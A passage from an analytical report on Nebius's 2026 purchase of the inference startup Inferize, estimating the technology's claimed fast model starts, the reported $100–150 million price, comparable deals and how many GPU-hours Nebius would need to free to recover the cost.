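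The size of the model matters just as much. At 12.5 gigabytes per second, the limit of H Company's network, the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would arrive in 11 seconds, so a start "in seconds" from remote storage is conceivable. A trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes would take 80 seconds to arrive, before any engine set-up. To start it in 30 seconds, Inferize would need to collect the weights from several places at once or already have them in the server's main memory. *Cloudburst* reports copying from main memory at 38 gigabytes per second. Eight GPUs each copying at that speed would have the weights in just over three seconds, if the memory could supply them all at once.

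Faster loading would not be enough, though, because setting up the engine can itself take from half a minute to several minutes. A system that starts the largest models in under half a minute must therefore avoid much of the set-up, perhaps by restoring a saved engine, as Snowflake and NVIDIA do. If Inferize does this, its start times might apply only to models that have already run on similar hardware, and a first start could still take minutes.

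Nebius describes the technology in broader terms. According to Scott (2026), in *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Acquires Inferize To Boost AI Inference Platform Capabilities*, it is meant to reduce idle GPU time when new replicas come online during a rise in demand and when a model's weights change, as they do repeatedly in reinforcement learning. A weight update needs no engine set-up, so if Inferize's software helps with both, it probably includes some method of moving weights. But Nebius may have mentioned weight updates only as another case in which GPUs sit idle.

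Reinforcement learning is a growing source of work for Nebius. On its last earnings call before the purchase, the company said customers who develop their own models also need inference to generate training attempts, test the models and produce synthetic training data. These customers would notice faster weight updates even if the number of replicas stayed the same.

The Israeli business newspaper TheMarker reported that Inferize's technology automatically adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Nebius приобрела израильский ИИ-стартап Inferize через десять месяцев после его создания* (2026). That describes autoscaling, which is a separate problem from starting a replica quickly. Software that handled both would be worth more, but Globes describes only faster starts and the closer match with demand that they allow. TheMarker may have reported that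 closer match, the intended result of faster starts, as if it were a feature.

Globes, Scott and TLV Partners give no benchmark, customer result or technical paper to support the claims. They also don't say where the weights are stored before a model starts, how much memory the method uses, or whether it works with vLLM, SGLang or another engine. Memory use is especially important because a method that keeps every model in main memory needs more servers as the number of models grows.

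The purchase is some evidence that the prototype works, because Nebius had a strong reason to test it before spending a nine-figure sum, and its engineers already run the kind of service it was built for. But a buyer that also wants the people who wrote a prototype can be satisfied if it succeeds on a few models. The sale is therefore weak evidence of how large the improvement is on Token Factory's roughly 60 open models, or on the custom models that customers upload.

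### The sale

CTech reported on 30 September 2026 that Nebius was exploring another Israeli acquisition for $100–150 million. Nebius announced the purchase of Inferize the next day. Its release, *Nebius acquires Inferize to strengthen Nebius Token Factory's production inference stack* (2026), lists two benefits at the top: technology that cuts the time needed to launch and scale large models, and a group of experienced systems engineers.

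Nebius bought the whole of Inferize, whereas it only licensed Clarifai's software. It therefore controls who else can use Inferize's technology, including any rival that had hoped to buy the product.

Danila Shtan, Nebius's chief technology officer, presented the purchase as filling a gap in the service. According to 金融界's paraphrase, he said fast GPUs and well-optimised models are not enough because the whole system has to respond when demand changes, including by adding capacity quickly. The Eigen AI and Clarifai deals had not been mainly about the speed of adding capacity.

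Inferize's engineers are joining Nebius's inference team, which will build their technology into Token Factory. Shtan expects them to contribute well beyond that first project. Bortnikov said the team would work on all parts of the system with the aim of "serving more customer demand from every GPU". Neither Globes nor 金融界 gives a date by which customers should see faster starts.

By then Nebius had a large research centre in Israel, and CTech reported in 2024 that its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, had been living in the country. In May 2025 the company won the contract to build Israel's national AI supercomputer, a project with half a billion shekels in funding. The machine opened in January 2026 with 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs set aside for technology companies and academic researchers at reduced prices. That month Nebius also agreed to lease 80 megawatts of data-centre capacity at two Israeli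 sites.

Nebius then bought Tavily in February. In April it was in talks to buy AI21, an Israeli developer of language models, after a deal between AI21 and Nvidia fell through. By 19 May AI21 was cutting most of its workforce and turning to AI agents. The talks suggest that Nebius was considering a range of Israeli AI companies, of which Inferize was among the youngest and the closest to Nebius's existing business.

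### How much Nebius paid

Nebius disclosed no financial terms. CTech puts the deal at $100–150 million, and Globes puts it at $100–130 million. The original Hebrew version of the Globes article, Meytal Vaizberg's *הסטארט-אפ הוקם לפני עשרה חודשים, ונמכר במעל 100 מיליון ד'* (2026), calls the figure an estimate, although the subheading of the English version says Nebius "will pay" it.

Both ranges start at $100 million, and their upper ends differ by $20 million. They may come from the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be. Still, $100 million is a reasonable approximate minimum, because both newspapers cover Israeli startups closely and neither mentions a smaller figure.

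Conditional payments could explain the spread in the reported price. Part of the price reported for Tavily, for example, depended on targets. Nebius might similarly have guaranteed about $100 million for Inferize, with the rest due if the technology reaches production or the founders stay for a certain time. Neither newspaper reports such conditions for Inferize, however, and their sources may simply not have known the exact price.

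If Nebius paid mostly in shares, as it did for Eigen AI, the amount would also depend on the date or period used to value them. According to Scott, Nebius's shares rose 115.8% in the six months to early October. If the companies had agreed on a number of shares worth $100 million and the share price then rose 20% before the announcement, one source could correctly report a price of $100 million and another $120 million.

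The price was high relative to the amount invested, but not unusual for Nebius. Inferize sold for 10 to 15 times the $10 million it had raised. Tavily's $275 million price was 11 times the $25 million that CTech reports it had raised. But Tavily already had revenue and users, while Inferize had only a prototype.

TLV's return depends on how much of Inferize it owned, which neither newspaper reports. If it owned 25%, for example, it would receive $25 million from a $100 million sale, two and a half times its $10 million investment in less than nine months. Tzafrir called the sale "an extraordinary feat". It was clearly a quick success for the investor, but his praise is not evidence of how well the technology works.

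### The price per employee

The price works out to $5.9–7.6 million for each of the 17 employees using Globes's range, and up to $8.8 million using CTech's. The figure for Eigen AI was about $32 million per employee, at least four times the amount based on Globes's range.

The proceeds of a sale go to the shareholders, who normally include the investor, the founders and any employees with shares or options, so the price per employee is not what each employee receives. Suppose TLV owned 25% of Inferize, the founders 60% and the other employees 15%. In a sale at $100 million, the other employees would share $15 million. If the 17 employees included the founders, the other 15 would receive an average of $1 million each. A different division of the shares could double or halve that average without changing the price per employee.

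The price also doesn't show how much Nebius paid for the people and how much for the software. Seventeen engineers working for ten months at $250,000 a year each would cost about $3.5 million. By Globes's price range, Nebius paid roughly 28 to 37 times that. Much of the premium must be for the existing prototype, for the team's ability to improve it, or for keeping both away from competitors.

The team was probably a large part of the reason for the purchase. ABI Research's *Nebius Strengthens Its Token Factory with Eigen AI and Clarifai* argues that talent, as well as technology, drives acquisitions in inference. Nebius gave the engineers as much prominence as the technology in its announcement, and Shtan looked beyond their first project. If Nebius had wanted only the prototype, it could have tried to license it.

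On that view, the lower price per employee at Inferize is unsurprising. Nebius had already worked with Eigen AI, whose optimised models had done well in public tests. Inferize's engineers had a track record from Granulate, but their new software had not been publicly tested. The gap may also exist because faster calculation helps with every token a GPU produces, whereas faster starts matter mainly when the number of replicas or the choice of models changes.

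A company bought for its people can lose value when they leave. Intel bought Granulate in 2022, and by the end of 2025 or soon after, two of its former executives had started Inferize. Others have done the same. GeekWire's *Former Apple leaders raise $16M for stealthy Seattle startup* reports that Mohammad Rastegari, a co-founder of Xnor, which Apple bought, later started the inference company ElastixAI with another Xnor veteran. Yodar Shafrir, an engineer at the GPU software company Run:ai, co-founded ScaleOps, which adjusts computing resources automatically. Buyers commonly guard against such departures by spreading payments over several years, on condition that the founders stay. Globes and 金融界 do not mention what Bortnikov and Gorbonos agreed to.

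### Other sales of infrastructure startups

The table compares Inferize with three startups whose software also gets more work out of limited hardware. Their prices give a rough sense of the market.

| Startup | Buyer | Purpose of its software | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xnor | Apple, 2020 | Running AI on small devices | About $200 million |
| Granulate | Intel, 2022 | Making better use of ordinary processors | About $650 million |
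| Run:ai | Nvidia, 2024 | Sharing GPUs among many jobs | About $700 million |
| Inferize | Nebius, 2026 | Starting large models faster | $100–150 million |

Run:ai's work was the closest to Inferize's. Both companies tried to reduce the time that GPUs sit idle, and TLV Partners was an early investor in both. Run:ai's software manages a company's GPUs as one pool, so that idle teams don't hold processors that other teams need. TechRound's *3. ScaleOps* calls it a GPU orchestration startup. But when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, the company was six years old and had a finished product and paying customers. Granulate, too, had spent four years building a business. For the higher prices of these two companies, the buyers also got sales, customer relationships and proof that the software worked on other companies' machines, none of which Inferize could offer.

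Xnor is a looser comparison because it specialised in edge AI, which runs models on devices such as phones and cameras instead of in a data centre, and Apple could use its work across a very large number of products. Nebius can also profit in a different way from Intel and Nvidia, which sell processors that become more attractive with better software. Nebius runs the GPUs itself and can use whatever GPU time Inferize saves.

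Comparisons like these tend to make any price look normal, because sales for hundreds of millions of dollars get press coverage, while many small startups sell for little more than the money they raised or close without a buyer. A fair comparison would include young infrastructure companies with a prototype and no customers, most of which never make the news.

Investors were also paying high prices for stakes in inference startups that were not for sale. In January 2026, around the time Inferize raised its $10 million, Inferact raised $150 million at an $800 million valuation, according to Cooley's *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026). The creators and main developers of vLLM founded Inferact, so it began with software that many inference providers already used.

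The investors paid $150 million for between 16% and 19% of Inferact, depending on whether the $800 million valuation included their own money. Because they bought only part of the company, the valuation is not the same as a sale price. Still, the round shows that by 2026 a neocloud with $100–150 million could buy only a small stake in the leading inference startup or the whole of a new one.

Nebius's American competitor CoreWeave instead bought Weights & Biases, OpenPipe, Marimo and Monolith. Scott describes these purchases as a way to broaden CoreWeave's platform and deepen its ties with customers across development and deployment. Weights & Biases, for instance, makes tools that developers use to record and compare their training runs. Such products give customers a reason to use a cloud every day. Inferize's software shortens the wait when traffic rises, but customers may never notice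 it otherwise.

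## October to December 2026: what Nebius can gain from faster starts

Nebius published its first results after the purchase on 12 November 2026. Revenue for July to September was $980.8 million, almost seven times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million but a net loss of $37.5 million, mainly because of interest and a one-off cost of getting bondholders to convert to shares. It expected full-year revenue near the bottom of its $3.0–3.4 billion forecast, and its shares fell about 10% before the market opened.

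ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026) reports that some of Nebius's new capacity in other companies' data centres, including later stages of a project in New Jersey, was also delayed to the first half of 2027. The customer contracts tied to it remained in force.

Neither 金融界 nor ServerNews mentions Inferize, start-up times, a new Token Factory release or another acquisition in its account of the results. No report on the integration had appeared by early December.

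Two months may be too short for Inferize's team to deliver features. Nebius announced the Eigen AI and Clarifai deals in May. In August, co-founder Roman Chernin told investors that both teams had fully joined Token Factory and begun delivering features, according to Zhitong Finance's translated record of the call, *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call*. At the same pace, Inferize's first features would appear around January 2027.

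### How much of the business the technology can reach

Nebius's largest customers buy capacity in bulk and run their own software on it. Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025) puts the Microsoft contract at $17.4–19.4 billion. On the same day, Nebius (2025) announced a first contract with Meta, worth about $3 billion over five years. Kataria (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports a larger five-year Meta contract, worth up to $27 billion.

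| Contract | Total value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $17.4–19.4 billion | $3.5–3.9 billion, if it lasts five years |
| Meta, November 2025 | About $3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Meta, the larger contract | Up to $27 billion | Up to $5.4 billion |

Together the three could bring in up to $9.9 billion a year, about four-fifths of the $12–13 billion that Nebius forecasts for 2027. Without the larger Meta contract, they would bring in $4.1–4.5 billion, about a third of the forecast. Nebius expected revenue from the first two to grow during 2026 and reach its full annual level from 2027, according to StatementDog's *Nebius Group NV (NBIS) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

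Four-fifths is probably too high for 2027. Since the start of July, Nebius has signed more than $12 billion of new contracts, and four software companies (Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake) have made their first multi-year agreements with it. If the new contracts last three years, they will bring in about $4 billion a year. That plus $9.9 billion would exceed the forecast, so some of the contracts must start late or bring in less than their maximum.

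Half is a reasonable working figure for the bulk share. Quartr's *Nebius Group (NBIS) Q3 2025 earnings summary* reports that in November 2025, long-term contracts already accounted for more than half of the annual revenue rate Nebius was targeting for the end of 2026. For the latest quarter, 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) gives AI cloud revenue as $974 million of the $981 million total, but doesn't separate bulk contracts from the rest. Bulk buyers may also take up a larger share of capacity than of revenue, since large, long commitments usually earn a discount.

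The other half includes Token Factory as well as AI developers such as Cohere and Reflection, which signed contracts of one to three years in the second quarter. The four largest deals of that kind averaged more than $1 billion. Chief financial officer Dado Alonso said in August that Token Factory was adding to revenue and profit, but gave no amount. The calculations below are based on a guess that Token Factory will use a tenth of Nebius's GPU time in 2027.

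### Earning back the price

The midpoint of the price range Globes reported is $115 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that equals 38 million GPU-hours, or 4,400 GPUs working for a year. At Nebius's list price of $4.50 an hour for an H100 without a commitment, it equals 2,900 GPUs for a year.

Large customers, however, negotiate by the megawatt. According to ServerNews, contracts from the third quarter were worth more than $25 million per megawatt a year. If each GPU draws 1.3 kilowatts, as in an H100 server, a megawatt powers about 770 of them, and each brings in about $32,500 a year. Newer GPUs draw more power, so a megawatt runs fewer of them and each has to bring in more.

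| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | GPU-years to match $115 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | Assumed | 4,400 |
| $3.71 | $25 million per megawatt, 1.3 kilowatts per GPU | 3,500 |
| $4.50 | Nebius's list price for an H100 | 2,900 |
| $5.71 | $25 million per megawatt, 2 kilowatts per GPU (assumed) | 2,300 |

At $25 million per megawatt, Nebius would have to free 4.6 megawatts for a year to recover the purchase price, whichever GPUs it uses. In August it expected to have 800 to 1,000 megawatts connected by the end of 2026, and 4.6 megawatts is about 0.5 per cent of that.

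Nebius did not give the size of its fleet on the August call, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Quarterly revenue of $974 million corresponds to 147,000 GPUs rented around the clock at $3 per GPU-hour, or 98,000 at $4.50. The break-even is 3% of the fleet for a year in both cases, because a higher price reduces the estimated fleet and the number of GPUs needed to break even by the same proportion. The break-even falls to 0.9% when measured against the revenue forecast for 2027.

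Inferize's technology cannot reach most of Nebius's GPU fleet, which makes the purchase price harder to recover. If Token Factory uses a tenth of the fleet's GPU time in 2027, Nebius would have to free about 9% of that tenth to recover the price in one year, or 3% a year over three years. If Token Factory uses only a twentieth, both percentages double. Freed time counts only if Nebius was paying for it itself and then finds a buyer for it.

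### Customers who already pay for idle GPUs

Microsoft and Meta pay for their capacity whether or not they use it. If Meta's models started ten times as fast, Meta would get more work out of the GPUs, but Nebius would earn the same.

Dedicated endpoints on Token Factory have a similar problem. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, the retailer in the earlier example would pay $1,728 a day for its two spare replicas of eight GPUs each. If faster starts let it give up one of them, Nebius loses $864 a day in revenue. Nebius recovers that revenue when it rents those eight GPUs to another customer.

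Nebius can still benefit if it charges more for endpoints that start quickly, or if those endpoints attract customers. Some companies that rent GPUs might move to Token Factory. According to Zhitong Finance, chief revenue officer Marc Boroditsky described one that had signed for a large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in May and was also looking at Token Factory. A lower bill could also persuade the retailer to move more of its work to Nebius. But these gains depend on customers choosing a provider partly for its start-up times, and there is little evidence yet that they do. The objection holds for bulk contracts, so the break-even calculation should exclude them.

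### Popular models that are always running

The most popular open models on Token Factory's shared endpoints have users at every hour, so they never have to start from nothing. Their traffic also rises slowly each day relative to their size. If a model needs 60 replicas at night and 100 at midday, and the load climbs steadily over four hours, Nebius has to add one replica every six minutes. By the spare-capacity formula, a ten-minute start then requires 1.7 spare replicas, so instant starts could save less than 2% of the midday total. Slow starts matter more during surges, though, and Nixon and colleagues found that popular models have surges too.

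When users switch to a newly released model, Nebius also has to stop replicas of the old one and start the new one on the same GPUs. Chernin listed five open models that had come out in the four weeks before the August call, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and a sixth that came out that day. Little GPU time is lost in a switch. If Nebius moves 40 replicas of eight GPUs each and every start leaves them idle for ten minutes, it loses 53 GPU-hours, worth $240 at list price. The benefit of a fast start is that customers don't have to queue on launch day, when they are deciding which provider to try. For popular models, Inferize's technology is therefore likely to improve the service more than it reduces the number of GPUs Nebius needs.

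### Batch work on spare GPUs

Nebius can run half-price batch jobs on its reserve GPUs until urgent requests arrive. If a spare H100 earns half of the full $4.50 an hour this way, freeing it for full-price work adds only $2.25 an hour, and the break-even doubles from 2,900 to 5,800 GPU-years. Batch work could earn more than half the full-price rate, since the engine can run larger batches and get more tokens from each GPU.

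This works best when the batch job and the urgent requests use the same model, because the replica is already running and the engine only has to put urgent requests first. A spare GPU for a retailer's own version of Llama is harder to keep busy, because few other customers, if any, have batch work for that model. Nebius could run someone else's model on it, but would then have to swap the weights back when the retailer's traffic rose. That would be too risky with a ten-minute start, but feasible with a ten-second one if the retailer accepted a ten-second delay.

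Faster starts therefore make more of the spare GPUs usable for batch work, and the two savings are partly additive. Nebius also needs enough batch work to fill those GPUs, though it can rent out some of them as preemptible machines instead.

### Free software that does much of the same

Nebius could have started with free methods such as vLLM's sleep mode and Snowflake's software, which restored some of the largest models in about 33 seconds. Snowflake has since become a multi-year Nebius customer, so at least one company renting Nebius's GPUs has its own fast-start method.

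Most of the saving in spare capacity comes from the first big cut in start-up time. In the earlier example of steadily rising demand, a ten-minute start requires 20 spare replicas, a 33-second start 1.1, and a ten-second start 0.33. If Snowflake's method works for a model, even a product three times as fast would save less than one additional replica.

The public methods leave gaps, though, mainly in first starts and moves to different GPUs. Someone also has to make the code work with about 60 open models, customers' own versions of them and each new release of the inference engine. The 17 engineers from Inferize can do that work even if their own method is no better than Snowflake's.

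Nebius's engineers could do it too, given time. If Inferize gives them a six-month head start, as chief technology officer Danila Shtan said Eigen AI did, the savings in those months would have to reach $115 million to cover the price, a rate of $230 million a year. That is 1.8% of the revenue forecast for 2027, or 18% of Token Factory's revenue if it brings in a tenth of the total, as assumed. This is a lot to save, so on GPU savings alone, the price makes sense only if Inferize's technology does something that the free methods cannot, or if the team goes on to improve other parts of inference.

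### Custom models with uneven demand

Nebius should gain most from faster starts where many customers have their own models and use each for only part of the day. Shtan estimates that customers have adjusted the model in about 95% of Nebius's inference cases, which suggests there are many candidates, although some use LoRA add-ons and can already share a replica.

Suppose 200 customers each have a custom 70-billion-parameter model and use it for two hours during an eight-hour working day. If starts take ten minutes, a careful provider keeps all 200 models running, though on average only 50 are in use at once during those hours. If the customers act independently, that number will rarely exceed 70, so a provider with nearly instant starts can manage with 70 replicas. At two H100s each, this frees 260 GPUs, worth $10.2 million a year at list price. Nebius would need about 2,200 such models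 to recover $115 million in a year.

Memory would not prevent this, at least in the example. The 200 models' weights total 28 terabytes, and the 18 servers that hold 70 replicas would have 36 terabytes of main memory at 2 terabytes each. But each server could keep only about 14 models ready. If a model's usual server was full, its weights would have to load over the network, and fast loading matters most in that case.

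On dedicated endpoints, most of the saving from faster starts would go to customers. If Nebius instead sold custom models by the token, as it does with shared ones, it could run 200 models on 70 replicas and keep part of the saving. Customers would pay less than they do now for a replica that sits idle most of the day, and Nebius would earn more per GPU.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, weight updates waste GPU time. If a 15-minute round includes a 100-second update, the GPUs that generate attempts are idle for 11% of the round. Cutting the update to the 1.3 seconds reported in *fabric-lib* would recover nearly all of that time.

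These customers rent the GPUs, so they pay for the idle time. Nebius has a better chance of charging them for the improvement than it has with a chatbot, because some are in a hurry. Boroditsky said that customers were renting dedicated clusters for three to six months to finish a large training run or a sprint of reinforcement learning before a release, and that a few weeks mattered a great deal to them. If everything else has to wait for attempts to be generated, an 11% saving would shorten a six-month project by about 20 days.

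Zhitong Finance reports that such clusters cost $40–50 million per megawatt a year, so six months of a 10-megawatt cluster would cost at least $200 million. If half of its GPUs generate attempts, about $11 million of that would pay for time lost to updates. Nebius might win a contract by promising to remove that loss, but developers able to run such large clusters may well have fast weight transfers already. Smaller companies that use Token Factory to train their models are more likely to need them from Nebius.

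### Why a shortage raises the value of each freed GPU

A freed GPU is worth more when a customer is waiting for it. If Nebius had GPUs to spare, freeing an H100 would save at most 81 cents an hour: 13 cents of electricity and, if Nebius could put off buying another chip, 68 cents of that chip's cost. Recovering $115 million would take 16,200 GPU-years at that rate, but 2,900 if customers were waiting to pay $4.50 an hour.

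Nebius had customers waiting in August, when it said it had sold all its available capacity. Its first auction of computing capacity brought a price 15% above the most it had ever charged for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Contracts of up to six months cost about twice as much per megawatt as those of one to three years. According to ServerNews, Nebius's third-quarter figures showed that it expected revenue from comparable contracts to cover their cost in 19 months, down from 22.

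Nebius could not get the highest prices for every GPU it freed. Buyers of short contracts want whole clusters, so a pair of GPUs free for 20 minutes in Finland is no use to them. To sell to them, Nebius would first have to reduce its standing reserve permanently and collect the freed servers in one place. Otherwise it can use the spare time to generate more tokens or run batch jobs.

Data centre delays make the GPUs that Inferize frees more useful, because those GPUs need no new building or power supply. But if Inferize's features arrive in early 2027, the delayed sites will be opening and Nebius will be starting to spend a planned $40–45 billion on more capacity that year. Other companies are also building, and Elon Musk's xAI has begun selling computing power to outside customers. Nebius is betting that the shortage will last. It told investors that it could have sold all its planned 2027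 capacity in August, but held some back in the hope of a better price nearer delivery. If the new supply lowers prices instead, each GPU that Inferize frees will earn less.
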